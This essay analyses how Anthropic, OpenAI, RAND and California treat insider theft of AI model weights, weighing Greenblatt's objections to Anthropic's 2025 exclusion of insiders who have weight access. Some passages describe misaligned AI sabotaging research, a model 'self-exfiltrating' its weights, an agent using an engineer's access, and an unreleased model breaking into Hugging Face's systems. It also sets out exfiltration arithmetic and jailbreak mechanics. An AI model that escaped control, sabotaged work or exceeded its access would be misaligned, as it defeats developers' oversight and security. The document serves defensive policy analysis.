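Other industries have recorded far more insider incidents, but it is hard to estimate from their figures what share of employees steal in a given year. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 attributed 35 percent of confirmed breaches to people inside the affected organization. Of those, 73 percent were mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person. Insiders therefore caused roughly 9 percent of all breaches (0.35 × 0.27) by something other than a mistake.

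The sample includes only breaches that somebody detected and that organizations or authorities shared with Verizon. The internal share had been 20 percent a year earlier, and Verizon had since added contributors that collect legally required breach notices, which include many errors. A change in who reports can therefore move the figure a great deal. A more basic limit is that the figure is a percentage of breaches, not of employees. It would be the same for a company with one dishonest employee in a hundred as for one with one in ten thousand, if outside attacks differed in the same proportion.

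Governments do recruit insiders at technology companies, though the known examples don't show how often this happens. In the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors charged that two Twitter employees had given Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the government. A jury convicted Abouammo on several counts in August 2022. A government that wanted model weights would need someone with quite different access, but a developer still can't dismiss recruitment by a state as theoretical.

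### What the absence of a known weight theft can show

The lack of any public case might suggest that insiders almost never steal weights. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people have had access, how long they have had it, and what share of thefts would become public.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers have each given 300 people access for three years, which makes 4,500 person-years. Let p be the yearly chance that one of these people successfully steals the weights, and v the chance that a theft becomes public. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no public theft is

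(1 − p × v)^4500

This falls to 5 percent when p × v is about 3 ÷ 4,500, or 0.00067. A higher product would make the clean record quite surprising, so 0.00067 ÷ v is a reasonable upper limit for p. The last column of the table applies that limit to a developer with 75 people who have access to the weights.

| Share of thefts that become public (v) | Upper limit on p | Yearly chance of at least one theft among 75 people |
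|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 39% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 92% |

The record would be fairly reassuring if every theft became public, but if only one in fifty did, it would be compatible with thefts every year at a majority of such developers. These rates are upper limits, so the true rate could be zero in every row. Readers can't tell from the clean record which row applies, because hidden thefts don't appear in it.

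The cases above suggest several reasons why v could be low. Google found most of Ding's uploads only after noticing that he had appeared before investors at a conference, which a more careful thief would have avoided. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went unnoticed for more than a year and a half. Companies may also keep quiet about the thefts they find, to protect their reputation or an investigation. Anthropic published its account of the contractor incident about four months after learning of it.

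How visible a theft becomes also depends on the thief's motive. An employee who believed that AI should be open to everyone would probably post the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, and thousands of people would notice within days. The probability v that such a theft becomes known is therefore close to 1, so the clean record is decent evidence that these thefts have been very rare. A foreign intelligence service would keep the weights secret and might use them only on its own machines, so the record provides almost no evidence about how often such services have stolen weights.

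## Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion and the objections to them

When Anthropic stopped claiming protection against staff with access to its weights, it argued that a theft by one of them would add little to the dangers that the ASL-3 Security Standard exists to prevent. It did not argue that such staff rarely steal. Ryan Greenblatt disputed Anthropic's argument on May 23, 2025, the day after Claude Opus 4 came out, and questioned whether Anthropic had been meeting its old standard. In 2026 Anthropic gave a different reason for the exclusion, which bears on Greenblatt's question.

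### The argument in the changelog

Anthropic gave its reasons in two sentences at the end of version 2.2 of its policy, one for each capability threshold that triggers the security standard.

For CBRN-3, the weapons threshold, the argument has three premises:

1. The harm requires large numbers of people to have access to an unguarded model.
2. They are more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak than through theft.
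3. Relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they do not significantly affect the risk.

For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating research, it has two:

1. The danger is that AI systems will sabotage work inside the company on their own initiative.
2. This generally does not require anyone to steal weights.

A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer almost any question it should refuse. Once somebody posts one online, anyone with an account can try it.

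Most of this reasoning applies to hackers as much as to employees. If a jailbreak is a more likely route to mass misuse than theft, that is true whoever steals the weights, and an AI system that sabotages its developer needs no help from employees or criminal gangs. Yet Anthropic kept criminal gangs in the scope clause and continued to require the security standard at both thresholds. Only the premise that few employees could steal the weights is specific to employees, so the case for excluding them but not gangs depends almost entirely on it.

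### Jailbreaks, leaks and the weapons threshold

Very few people want to start an epidemic, so the weapons risk from a model plausibly grows with the number of people who can use it without safeguards. In the comments on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that his main concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups, and that security against "most opportunistic attackers" would contain the threat. Anthropic's policy uses the same phrase to define its ASL-2 baseline. On Karnofsky's view, the weapons threshold may not need the stricter standard, let alone protection from Anthropic's own engineers.

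Greenblatt objected that a thief might steal a model for reasons unrelated to weapons. As models become more valuable, people have more reasons to steal them, and a stolen model could spread widely, giving many people access to it without safeguards. Meta's LLaMA spread this way after someone posted a link that let anyone get the weights. Greenblatt added that a leaked model could become more dangerous as people learned to get more out of it.

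Anthropic accepts part of this elsewhere in the same policy. When its staff test whether a model is safely below a threshold, they have to assume that theft is possible. They also leave some headroom in case someone steals the model in the following months and improves it until it crosses the threshold.

A leak also lasts longer than a jailbreak. Under the ASL-3 rules on misuse, Anthropic has to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, but it can't fix a copy of the model on someone else's machines. This matters because Anthropic defines the weapons threshold by what a person could achieve with up to a year of work. A jailbreak that worked for two weeks would help such a person much less than a model they could keep.

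The changelog compares only how likely the two events are. A fuller comparison would also include how many people get access and for how long, as in this table of invented figures.

| | Chance in a year | People who use it | Duration | Expected person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 50% | 10,000 | 14 days | 70,000 |
| Insider leaks the weights | 1% | 1,000 | 3 years | 10,950 |

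Here the leak is one-fiftieth as likely as the jailbreak but contributes about a sixth as much unguarded use. If 10,000 people could use the leaked copy, it would contribute more than the jailbreak. The table uses a smaller number because a model of several terabytes needs expensive hardware, although someone with the hardware could sell access. So even if Anthropic is right that jailbreaks are more likely, that doesn't settle which is the greater risk.

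A failure at Anthropic gives its argument some support. The gap in its biological-weapons classifiers for contractors covered 133 million exchanges over eleven months, according to The Next Web. A wrong setting gave tens of thousands of people less guarded access than Anthropic intended. This suggests that ordinary mistakes in running a model can expose it to far more people than most thefts would.

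According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is reassured about this gap partly because serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. That is sensible, but it makes sustained access more important relative to the number of users, and stealing a copy of the weights is the surest way to get sustained access.

The premise about the number of employees is the weakest of the three. The size of the group affects how likely a theft is, but a single thief could make the model available to everyone. Outsiders also can't check that the group is small. Greenblatt guessed that the definition might include anyone who can work with the weights outside a trusted, restricted interface, which could be a high fraction of employees. Anthropic would have a stronger argument if it gave some evidence that these employees are carefully vetted and unlikely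 to steal.

Even so, Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that security matters less for the weapons threshold, and in a later comment he called the new standard defensible for that threshold. He did not think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal. He roughly guessed that the models of the time would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if developers removed every safeguard, a terrible number but far short of the human extinction that worries him most. Anthropic's conclusion about weapons is therefore reasonable for a model like Opus 4, though its three premises don't fully support it.

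### Stolen models and AI research

As the AI research argument holds, a model could corrupt safety research from inside the company without anyone stealing its weights. The argument also fits the rest of the policy, which requires a written case about misaligned models at this threshold. But the threshold involves dangers besides sabotage. When Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, it warned of "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI" that might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. The warning appears in the same changelog as the explanation of the exclusion, two pages earlier.

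Greenblatt's objection is about this second danger. A model that could replace a junior researcher would also be fast and cheap, and better than people at some narrow tasks. He guessed that a model just past the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and thought that the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* implied about twice as fast. A hostile or less careful developer with the stolen weights would get much of that speed without Anthropic's precautions. A corporate espionage team would obviously want such a model, and could try to get it by paying an engineer who already has access.

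A buyer whose own models were nearly as good would gain little, and one without enough computing power could not run many copies. The objection is therefore strongest if the buyer is a developer with plenty of computing power but weaker models. Anthropic may have considered this case and judged it unlikely, but its stated premises don't address it.

Some forms of sabotage also involve copying weights. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. One was "self-exfiltration", in which the model copies itself out of the company's control. Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low, but an AI agent working through an engineer's account might start with much of the engineer's access. Controls that could stop the engineer from taking the weights would also help stop the agent, so even the danger Anthropic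 emphasizes gives it some reason to want them.

The AI research threshold mattered less in May 2025 than it does now, because Anthropic activated its protections then over concerns about weapons. By February 2026 it had committed to writing sabotage reports to the AI R&D-4 standard for every future model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It did this so that its compliance would not depend on difficult, subjective judgments about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

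According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Greenblatt's guess of 1.5 times falls in that range. If Anthropic is right about its own speed, a thief could now steal roughly the kind of model that worried Greenblatt.

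Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased internal model than in those of earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. The argument for the exclusion relies on what models can do, so it becomes harder to defend as those tests stop working.

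### One standard for a wide range of models

Greenblatt also pointed out that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for later models as well as the first one that needs it. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep using ASL-3 security until a model reached the next threshold for weapons or for AI research.

Anthropic's figures show how far away the next threshold for AI research is. The company estimated that the "effective compute" of leading models, which combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024:

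4.2 (computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

A model would cross the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, if it led to two years of such growth in one year. That is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. If computing power still grew only 4.2-fold, better methods would have to supply the remaining 1,225 ÷ 4.2, or about 290-fold. Better methods normally supply 2.8 × 3 = 8.4-fold a year, so this would be about 2.7 years of improvement in methods within one year.

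Under this definition, a model could double the pace at which methods improve and still need only ASL-3 security. Greenblatt thought the stricter standard might not apply until AI had made research about five times as fast, and he worried that Anthropic might be late to notice when that happened. He suggested the lower AI research threshold should trigger the stricter standard instead.

Greenblatt's concern about more capable future models was the least pressing part of his criticism when he published it, but it has held up best since. Anthropic could have replied that it would tighten security before its models became that capable, and it had promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Fifteen months later, its models were far more capable, but the August 2026 report still left out the same insiders, according to the blog post on the report's security content.

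### Criminals who use an employee's access

Greenblatt also argued that excluding employees could undermine the claim about outsiders, because criminals commonly break into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. He was "somewhat skeptical" that, if the exclusion covers a large fraction of technical staff, Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime without also meeting its old standard on insiders.

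Suppose an engineer could steal the weights, and a gang takes control of her account. If the gang can now do everything she can, it can steal the weights too. A company that can't claim to stop the engineer therefore can't claim to stop the gang. The gang also has more targets when more people could steal the weights.

The best reply is that a gang with an insider's account usually can't do everything the insider can. Under the controls Anthropic listed in February 2026, the obstacles the gang still faces depend on how far it has gotten.

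| What the gang controls | What still stands in its way |
|---|---|
| Her password | Her physical security key, and the need for an approved company device |
| A stolen login session, which it uses from its own machines | Rules that reject requests from outside approved networks, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts |
| Her laptop, when she has no access to the weights | A colleague who has to approve a request, and a ban on unapproved software |
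| Her laptop, during access that a colleague has approved | Storage rules, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring |

The obstacles in the first two rows would do little to stop a dishonest engineer, because she has her own key and laptop and works from an approved network. So Anthropic can be well protected against most hijacked accounts without being able to stop a willing insider. The reply succeeds to that extent, because meeting the old standard would be only one way to stop such gangs.

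The reply fails for the case in the last row. A gang that can stay hidden on the engineer's laptop only has to wait until she next does approved work. It then benefits from her key, device and network and her colleague's approval, because the access is genuine. The gang probably knows less than she does about where the files are, and she may notice something odd on her screen, but it is otherwise in almost the same position as a dishonest engineer.

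Anthropic therefore has to show either that gangs very rarely get this far or that its remaining controls would stop one that did. The ban on unapproved software is good evidence that gangs very rarely get this far, although attackers sometimes misuse approved programs. If Anthropic relied on the remaining controls, it would have to explain why the same storage rules, data limits and monitoring would not also stop most engineers who tried the same thing. If they would, Anthropic could extend its claim to cover at least some of those engineers.

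Greenblatt also pointed out that the exclusion makes it harder for employees to tell whether the company's security is falling short. Employees who understand security can judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under the old wording, an engineer who saw an easy way to steal them would have had evidence of a shortfall and could have reported it, whereas now she first has to work out whether an outsider could do the same.

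### A different reason in 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that its models did not "warrant protection" against these insiders. In its February 2026 reports, it instead listed sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques as out of scope because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Both reasons can be true, so the new wording doesn't prove that the earlier reason was an excuse. A homeowner may decide that a house doesn't need a vault and also be unable to afford one. Anthropic also did not withdraw the earlier reason, and it still rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible.

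The February 2026 sentence adds information that the changelog left out. In 2025 readers could have supposed that Anthropic was able to stop a dishonest engineer but saw no need to promise it, and the new sentence makes that hard to believe. Some doubt remains because the sentence covers insiders and states together, and most of the difficulty may be with states. But Anthropic applied the words to both groups, so it is reasonable to read them as an admission about insiders too.

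The two reasons also imply different things about when the exclusion should end. If Anthropic excludes insiders because current models don't warrant the protection, it should add the protection once models become dangerous enough, however expensive it is. If Anthropic excludes them because it hasn't built the protection yet, it may continue to do so even after models become that dangerous.

The February risk report is also inconsistent about who is out of scope. One appendix excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to systems that process weights. A footnote on the next page adds people who can request temporary access, as in the 2025 policy. An engineer who has to request access each time might be in scope under the first passage but not under the second. This looks more like loose drafting than a change of policy, but the difference affects whether many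 employees are in scope.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports the company's position that no developer of leading models, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. It also reports that the task is getting harder because new computing power keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, models are improving faster than the defenses around them, and thieves have a growing incentive to take weights.

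That growing incentive weakens the 2025 argument, which relied on the claim that theft by insiders would add little risk. The comparison with other developers doesn't answer this objection. Anthropic may not be to blame for failing to stop these insiders if nobody can, but a theft would be no less harmful.

Under a clause in the 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own share, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the weapons threshold and had much worse protections. He also wrote that other companies had made worse security commitments.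 Anthropic might therefore have had grounds to use the clause, but the changelog doesn't mention it. Anthropic argued instead that the protection was unnecessary, so it didn't have to acknowledge the risk as the clause required.

Anthropic's reasoning about its wider policy has moved in the same direction. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the 2026 rewrite dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, because Anthropic thought that keeping that commitment while others raced ahead would not make the world safer. Karnofsky supported the change.

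Some critics also thought the old promises were unrealistic. Habryka wrote that he had long considered Anthropic's security commitments too aggressive, and that people around the company had defended them because security was so important. On this view, Anthropic's mistake was to promise more than it could deliver, and in May 2025 it should have admitted that plainly instead of arguing that the protection was unnecessary.

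### Whether Anthropic met the old standard

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had violated its policy before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 protections once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed them. Anthropic had little reason to lower the standard eight days before release if its security already met the old one by then. If its security met only the new standard, Anthropic may have been breaking its own rules for a period before May 14.

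The February 2026 statement makes the first half of this suspicion more plausible, because if Anthropic had not achieved protection against insiders with access by then, it probably had not nine months earlier. But the old footnote required Anthropic to mitigate only "most" insider risk and did not define "most." The company could perhaps have argued that two-party authorization and monitoring were enough, even if some engineers could have bypassed them.

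Falling short of the standard would also not have been a breach by itself, because the policy provided for delays. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, purpose-built network. They had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to delete the weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the full standard was in place.

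Greenblatt listed several innocent explanations himself:

- Anthropic had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, or it deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until it had changed the policy.
- A late security assessment found problems, and Anthropic relied on temporary measures until the change.
- Anthropic decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections only after May 14.

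He hoped the last was wrong, because it would mean that Anthropic had made the decision within eight days of the release. He thought it would be especially bad to delay tests until after the standard had dropped.

Temporary measures would explain the timing well. Anthropic could have kept Opus 4 on an isolated network while testing it, but it could not have served customers from there. Before the release it would have needed either better permanent security or a lower standard. If it did use temporary measures, Anthropic followed its rules throughout, but it also lowered the standard to release the model, which is what Greenblatt objected to.

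One commenter defended such changes on the grounds that companies often understand a risk better as the decision approaches, and an honest one may then conclude that its earlier standard was too strict. The commenter accepted that outsiders can't easily tell this from a biased judgment. Greenblatt replied that safety policies are useful largely because people can criticize them in advance, so companies should generally not weaken one just as it is about to apply. He also noted that Anthropic had not explained the timing of its change. The commenter was fairly sympathetic to this reply and suggested a period for public comment before changes take effect. Greenblatt's point about timing is more convincing, since even a good reason for the new standard would not explain why Anthropic adopted it so late.

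In November 2025, the Anthropic employees cited the May change in answer to Habryka's complaint about cloud companies, which concerned the standard after the change. They didn't say in their replies whether the company had met the earlier requirements in the weeks before May 14.

A breach is therefore possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish one. The policy's procedures are well suited to determining whether one occurred. Anthropic promised to investigate possible violations and periodically publish information about them, and it commissions an outside review each year of whether it followed its procedures. It could settle most of the question by publishing the date it decided it could no longer rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4 and any interim measures its officers approved before May 14.

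## How other developers, RAND and the law treat insiders

RAND published its scale for grading weight security a year before Anthropic narrowed its promise. The scale puts dishonest employees in the same category as criminal syndicates and makes no exception for employees who work with the weights. OpenAI promises to protect against "internal adversaries" but does not specify which ones. California and the European Union have adopted rules that mention insiders, but neither sets a fixed level of protection developers must reach.

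### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system could probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has every control from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
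| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in the standard operations they can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, and warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer at SL2 could stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers and still lose its weights to one of its own engineers.

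RAND's scale first covers insiders at SL3. RAND groups them with syndicates because a robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark, RAND's example of a system at that level, therefore combines both sets of measures. A developer that wanted to stop only syndicates could leave out the measures that apply only to insiders, which would put it between SL2 and SL3. RAND has no name for that position, but it is roughly what Anthropic has claimed since May 2025.

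RAND also expected measures against insiders to help against outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. Greenblatt later relied on the same connection when objecting to Anthropic's exclusion.

RAND combined attackers' funding, skill, staff numbers and existing access into a single scale, on which each category of attacker has all the abilities of the categories below it. This scale fits insiders badly because an insider may have a great deal of access but little funding, skill or staff. An administrator with no hacking skill could defeat defenses that would stop a syndicate, while the syndicate might find a software flaw that the administrator never would. A developer that stops syndicates therefore can't assume that it also stops insiders, even though both belong to SL3.

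Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialized in insider threats, but the experts generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk and that developers should make significant efforts to reduce it. Some thought the details of SL3 should be slightly stricter, while others thought they should be slightly looser.

### Authorized staff at SL3

RAND's measures show that SL3 includes employees both with and without access to weights, a distinction RAND itself does not draw. Under the benchmark, even authorized users can't read any copy of the weights directly, because they could then easily copy them. This rule would make little sense if the developer trusted everyone it had authorized.

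One of RAND's examples shows how a developer could restrain these people without working out which of them are dishonest. Each approved researcher may take 1 gigabyte of results a month from a secured server. If the model takes up 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight, a thief could shrink it to 250 gigabytes by keeping only 4 bits of each weight, and still have a fairly good copy. Removing that much at 1 gigabyte a month would take almost 21 years.

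The quota is much weaker against a group. RAND suggests limiting it to about 50 accounts, and 50 researchers working together could take the same 250 gigabytes in five months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the files, since thieves may find better ways to compress them. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need about eight years and 50 would need two months.

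These quotas also conflict with RAND's suggested yearly limit of 1 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes, which 50 researchers using their full quotas would reach in about six days. To stay within the limit, a developer could allow each researcher only about 17 megabytes a month, which might be too little for research that produces images or large tables.

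The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The calculation suggests why both views are reasonable, since stopping a large group takes far tighter limits than stopping one person.

Limits on output protect weights only because nobody can memorize a terabyte of data. They protect research ideas much less. In July 2026, RAND identified 44 ways of stealing research ideas, compared with 38 for weights.

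### Measures against insiders

RAND proposes several other measures at SL3 that bear on insiders:

- **Screening.** The developer checks the background of every employee, and extensively screens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months.
- **Approval.** At least two people approve any change to sensitive code, with no way around the rule. Copying the full weights needs several people's approval each time, including that of a senior executive such as the head of information security.
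- **Delay.** Security staff review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out, even if the review takes a long time.
- **Monitoring.** People and software both check how staff use the weights. Staff know about it, which may deter some of them.
- **Testing.** A well-funded outside team receives employee credentials and tries to get at the weights as an insider would.
- **Independent layers.** The system has two layers of defense, and the developer believes that each would hold if the other failed completely.

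Independent layers are harder to achieve against insiders than they sound. If an administrator can change the limit on outgoing data and also switch off the monitoring system's logs, that administrator can defeat both protections, so by RAND's definition the developer has only one layer against that person.

RAND also wants employees to report suspicious behavior by colleagues. It cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, someone had noticed worrying behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest. This is decent evidence that reporting can help, but the study covers only thieves who were caught, and they may have been the less careful ones. It also doesn't show how many honest employees behaved in similar ways.

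SL3 also covers suppliers' staff. If a supplier's employees, code or services could reach sensitive material, the developer has to confirm that the supplier's security is as good as its own. RAND avoids some of the argument over whether a cloud provider's technician is an "insider", because the developer has to protect against the technician either way.

Anthropic has adopted several of these measures, including approval by a second person, monitoring and decoys. Its security staffing is also close to RAND's proposed benchmark of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. Anthropic reported 5.2 percent in May 2025. But its ASL-3 criteria no longer require insider tests.

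A developer that lacks one or two of these measures may still be at SL3. RAND presents its benchmarks as a rough guide, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and accepts that other controls might achieve the same result. A company that announces it has "implemented SL3" would therefore need to explain which measures it had replaced and why.

### Insiders who work for a state

RAND has no separate category for insiders whom a government has compromised. It treats recruitment as one of the methods an attacker may use, and describes five forms of it:

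- bribing or persuading an employee
- threatening an employee or their family
- training someone to get a job at the company
- gaining a hold over the company itself, for instance through an investment
- getting the company's leaders to approve the access

RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them, so a coerced engineer is a problem at SL3 as well as at the levels designed to stop states.

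RAND also notes that the people who recruit insiders don't have to reveal whom they work for, which makes Anthropic's scope clause hard to apply. Suppose someone in the company's hiring department breaks into a more sensitive system to help a self-described activist who may be an intelligence officer. She has no access to the weights, so Anthropic's promise covers her unless a state has compromised her, and neither she nor Anthropic may ever find out whether one has.

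The benchmark for SL4 makes it harder for two people to collude. No individual or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval. Changes to the software that controls access take effect only after at least 24 hours, so more people can object. Hardware limits the total data sent out each year to a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5 percent, and an administrator can't raise that limit by changing a setting. People with direct access go through a program comparable to the one the US military uses for nuclear weapons staff.

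At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone, and the company physically protects senior staff and people who handle sensitive material, which makes them harder to threaten. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The fifth form of recruitment is the hardest for a company's own controls to handle, because the people in charge approve the access. It resembles Habryka's example in which Anthropic sends its weights to the head of a rival firm. At SL4, RAND recommends telling all employees how to report suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

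### SL3 and ASL-3

The names "SL3" and "ASL-3" are easy to confuse, and the two standards cover many of the same attackers.

| Attacker | RAND's SL3 (2024) | Anthropic's ASL-3 (since May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, terrorists and industrial spies | Covered | Covered, except about ten groups with state-level resources or backing |
| Employee with no access to weights | Covered | Covered, unless a state has compromised them |
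| Employee who has access or can request it | Covered | Left out |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Not mentioned | Covered |
| State operations aimed at the developer | Left to SL4 and SL5 | Left out |

The third row is the main difference, and it is recent, since Anthropic's wording of October 2024 was much closer to SL3.

Anthropic lists RAND's report among the guidance it will follow "where appropriate", so it has never promised to meet SL3, and the exclusion doesn't break its commitment. But a reader who sees that a company has reached ASL-3 and looks up RAND's third level is likely to think the company claims it can stop its own engineers from stealing model weights.

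### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) ties security to what a model can do, as Anthropic's policy did. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI tracks these levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

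OpenAI says it designs its security to protect against "external and internal adversaries". For High models, it requires an analysis of both kinds of threat. It also limits access to what a person's job requires, reviews that access regularly and logs it. It says more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure.

The promise is weaker for access to the models themselves, which "may require additional approvals". OpenAI could therefore let an engineer acting alone access the weights without breaking this rule. It is also unclear how binding the list is, because OpenAI introduces the security practices with "We will require" but puts them in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards that it says readers should not treat as definitive. The wording about security probably takes priority because it is more specific.

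An engineer who steals weights would be an internal adversary in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's list of security controls doesn't exclude engineers with access, but it doesn't explicitly include them either. OpenAI doesn't promise a particular result against them. Its general test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, assesses this using an internal report that lists the controls against each route to harm and estimates the remaining risk. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

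The public framework does not specify which insiders OpenAI thinks it can stop, though the internal report may well do so. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the second version, AI Lab Watch asked OpenAI to discuss which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, citing Anthropic's policy as the inspiration. AI Lab Watch also suggested making it very hard even for staff to download weights, and publishing the results of simulated attacks. It noted that OpenAI had previously declined to share information about security incidents.

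Anthropic's list of attackers made the company easier to criticize. Greenblatt could object to the exclusion nine days after it took effect because Anthropic had written down which attackers it covered before and after the change. OpenAI's framework uses a general phrase, so OpenAI could become much worse at stopping its own engineers without changing the framework. Anthropic's explicit exclusion is therefore more informative, even though OpenAI's phrase sounds more protective.

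On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. Its "Insider threats" entry explicitly includes both employees and contractors. OpenAI screens and trains them, and monitors its internal systems for unusual activity. It also runs models in restricted environments that limit outgoing data by default, which would obstruct a human thief as well as a misbehaving model.

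OpenAI also lists "multi-party approval" among its access controls for unreleased weights. This is firmer than the earlier "may require additional approvals", though the document doesn't explain which kinds of access need approval or how many people must give it. Staff who use the model's parameters through an interface face limits on how fast they can take data out, but OpenAI doesn't say what those limits are.

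| Document | Insiders mentioned | Staff with access to weights | Main controls | Link to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3, 2024 | Yes, including disgruntled employees | Covered | Restricted interfaces, screening, approval, monitoring, insider tests | Left to developers |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Yes, "internal employees" | Left out | Access controls, fewer people with access, monitoring, audits | Applies from CBRN-3 or AI R&D-4 |
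| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Yes, "internal adversaries" | Not specified | Access by job need, logging, several approvals for critical changes | Applies from High |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes, employees and contractors | Not specified | Screening, training, monitoring, multi-party approval | Security measures not tied to its risk tiers |

Anthropic and OpenAI promise similar controls, so the table doesn't show which company's weights would be harder to steal. The companies differ mainly in what an outsider could hold them to. If an engineer with access stole Anthropic's weights, Anthropic could cite footnote 11 to argue that it had kept its promise. OpenAI has no such footnote, but after a similar theft it could argue that it had carried out the screening, monitoring and approvals it listed, and that it never promised they would succeed.

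The companies also differ in when the public learns of a change. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to publish a new version before it took effect. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its newer framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. OpenAI could therefore exclude a group of insiders from its security claim and release a model before anyone outside the company knew. A company also has to judge which changes are "material", and Anthropic described its own change about insiders as minor.

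### A model at OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI's strongest statement about insiders concerns Critical models. In April 2025 it wrote that its approach to these models "will need to be robust" against malicious people inside and outside the company, and against misaligned models. It had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had concluded that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected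 systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI now has a model that, by its own standard, it needs to protect against malicious insiders. The 2025 wording describes what OpenAI will need to do, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has done it. The wording also gives no reason to exclude staff with access, the insiders best placed to take Astra's weights.

Astra also shows how much Anthropic's argument for excluding insiders depends on the kind of harm. That argument concerned weapons misuse by large numbers of people, but a single criminal group could do great damage with a model that can break into well-protected systems, and would have a strong reason to pay an engineer for the weights. A developer that wanted to exclude insiders from its claim about a model like Astra would need a different argument.

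### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose.

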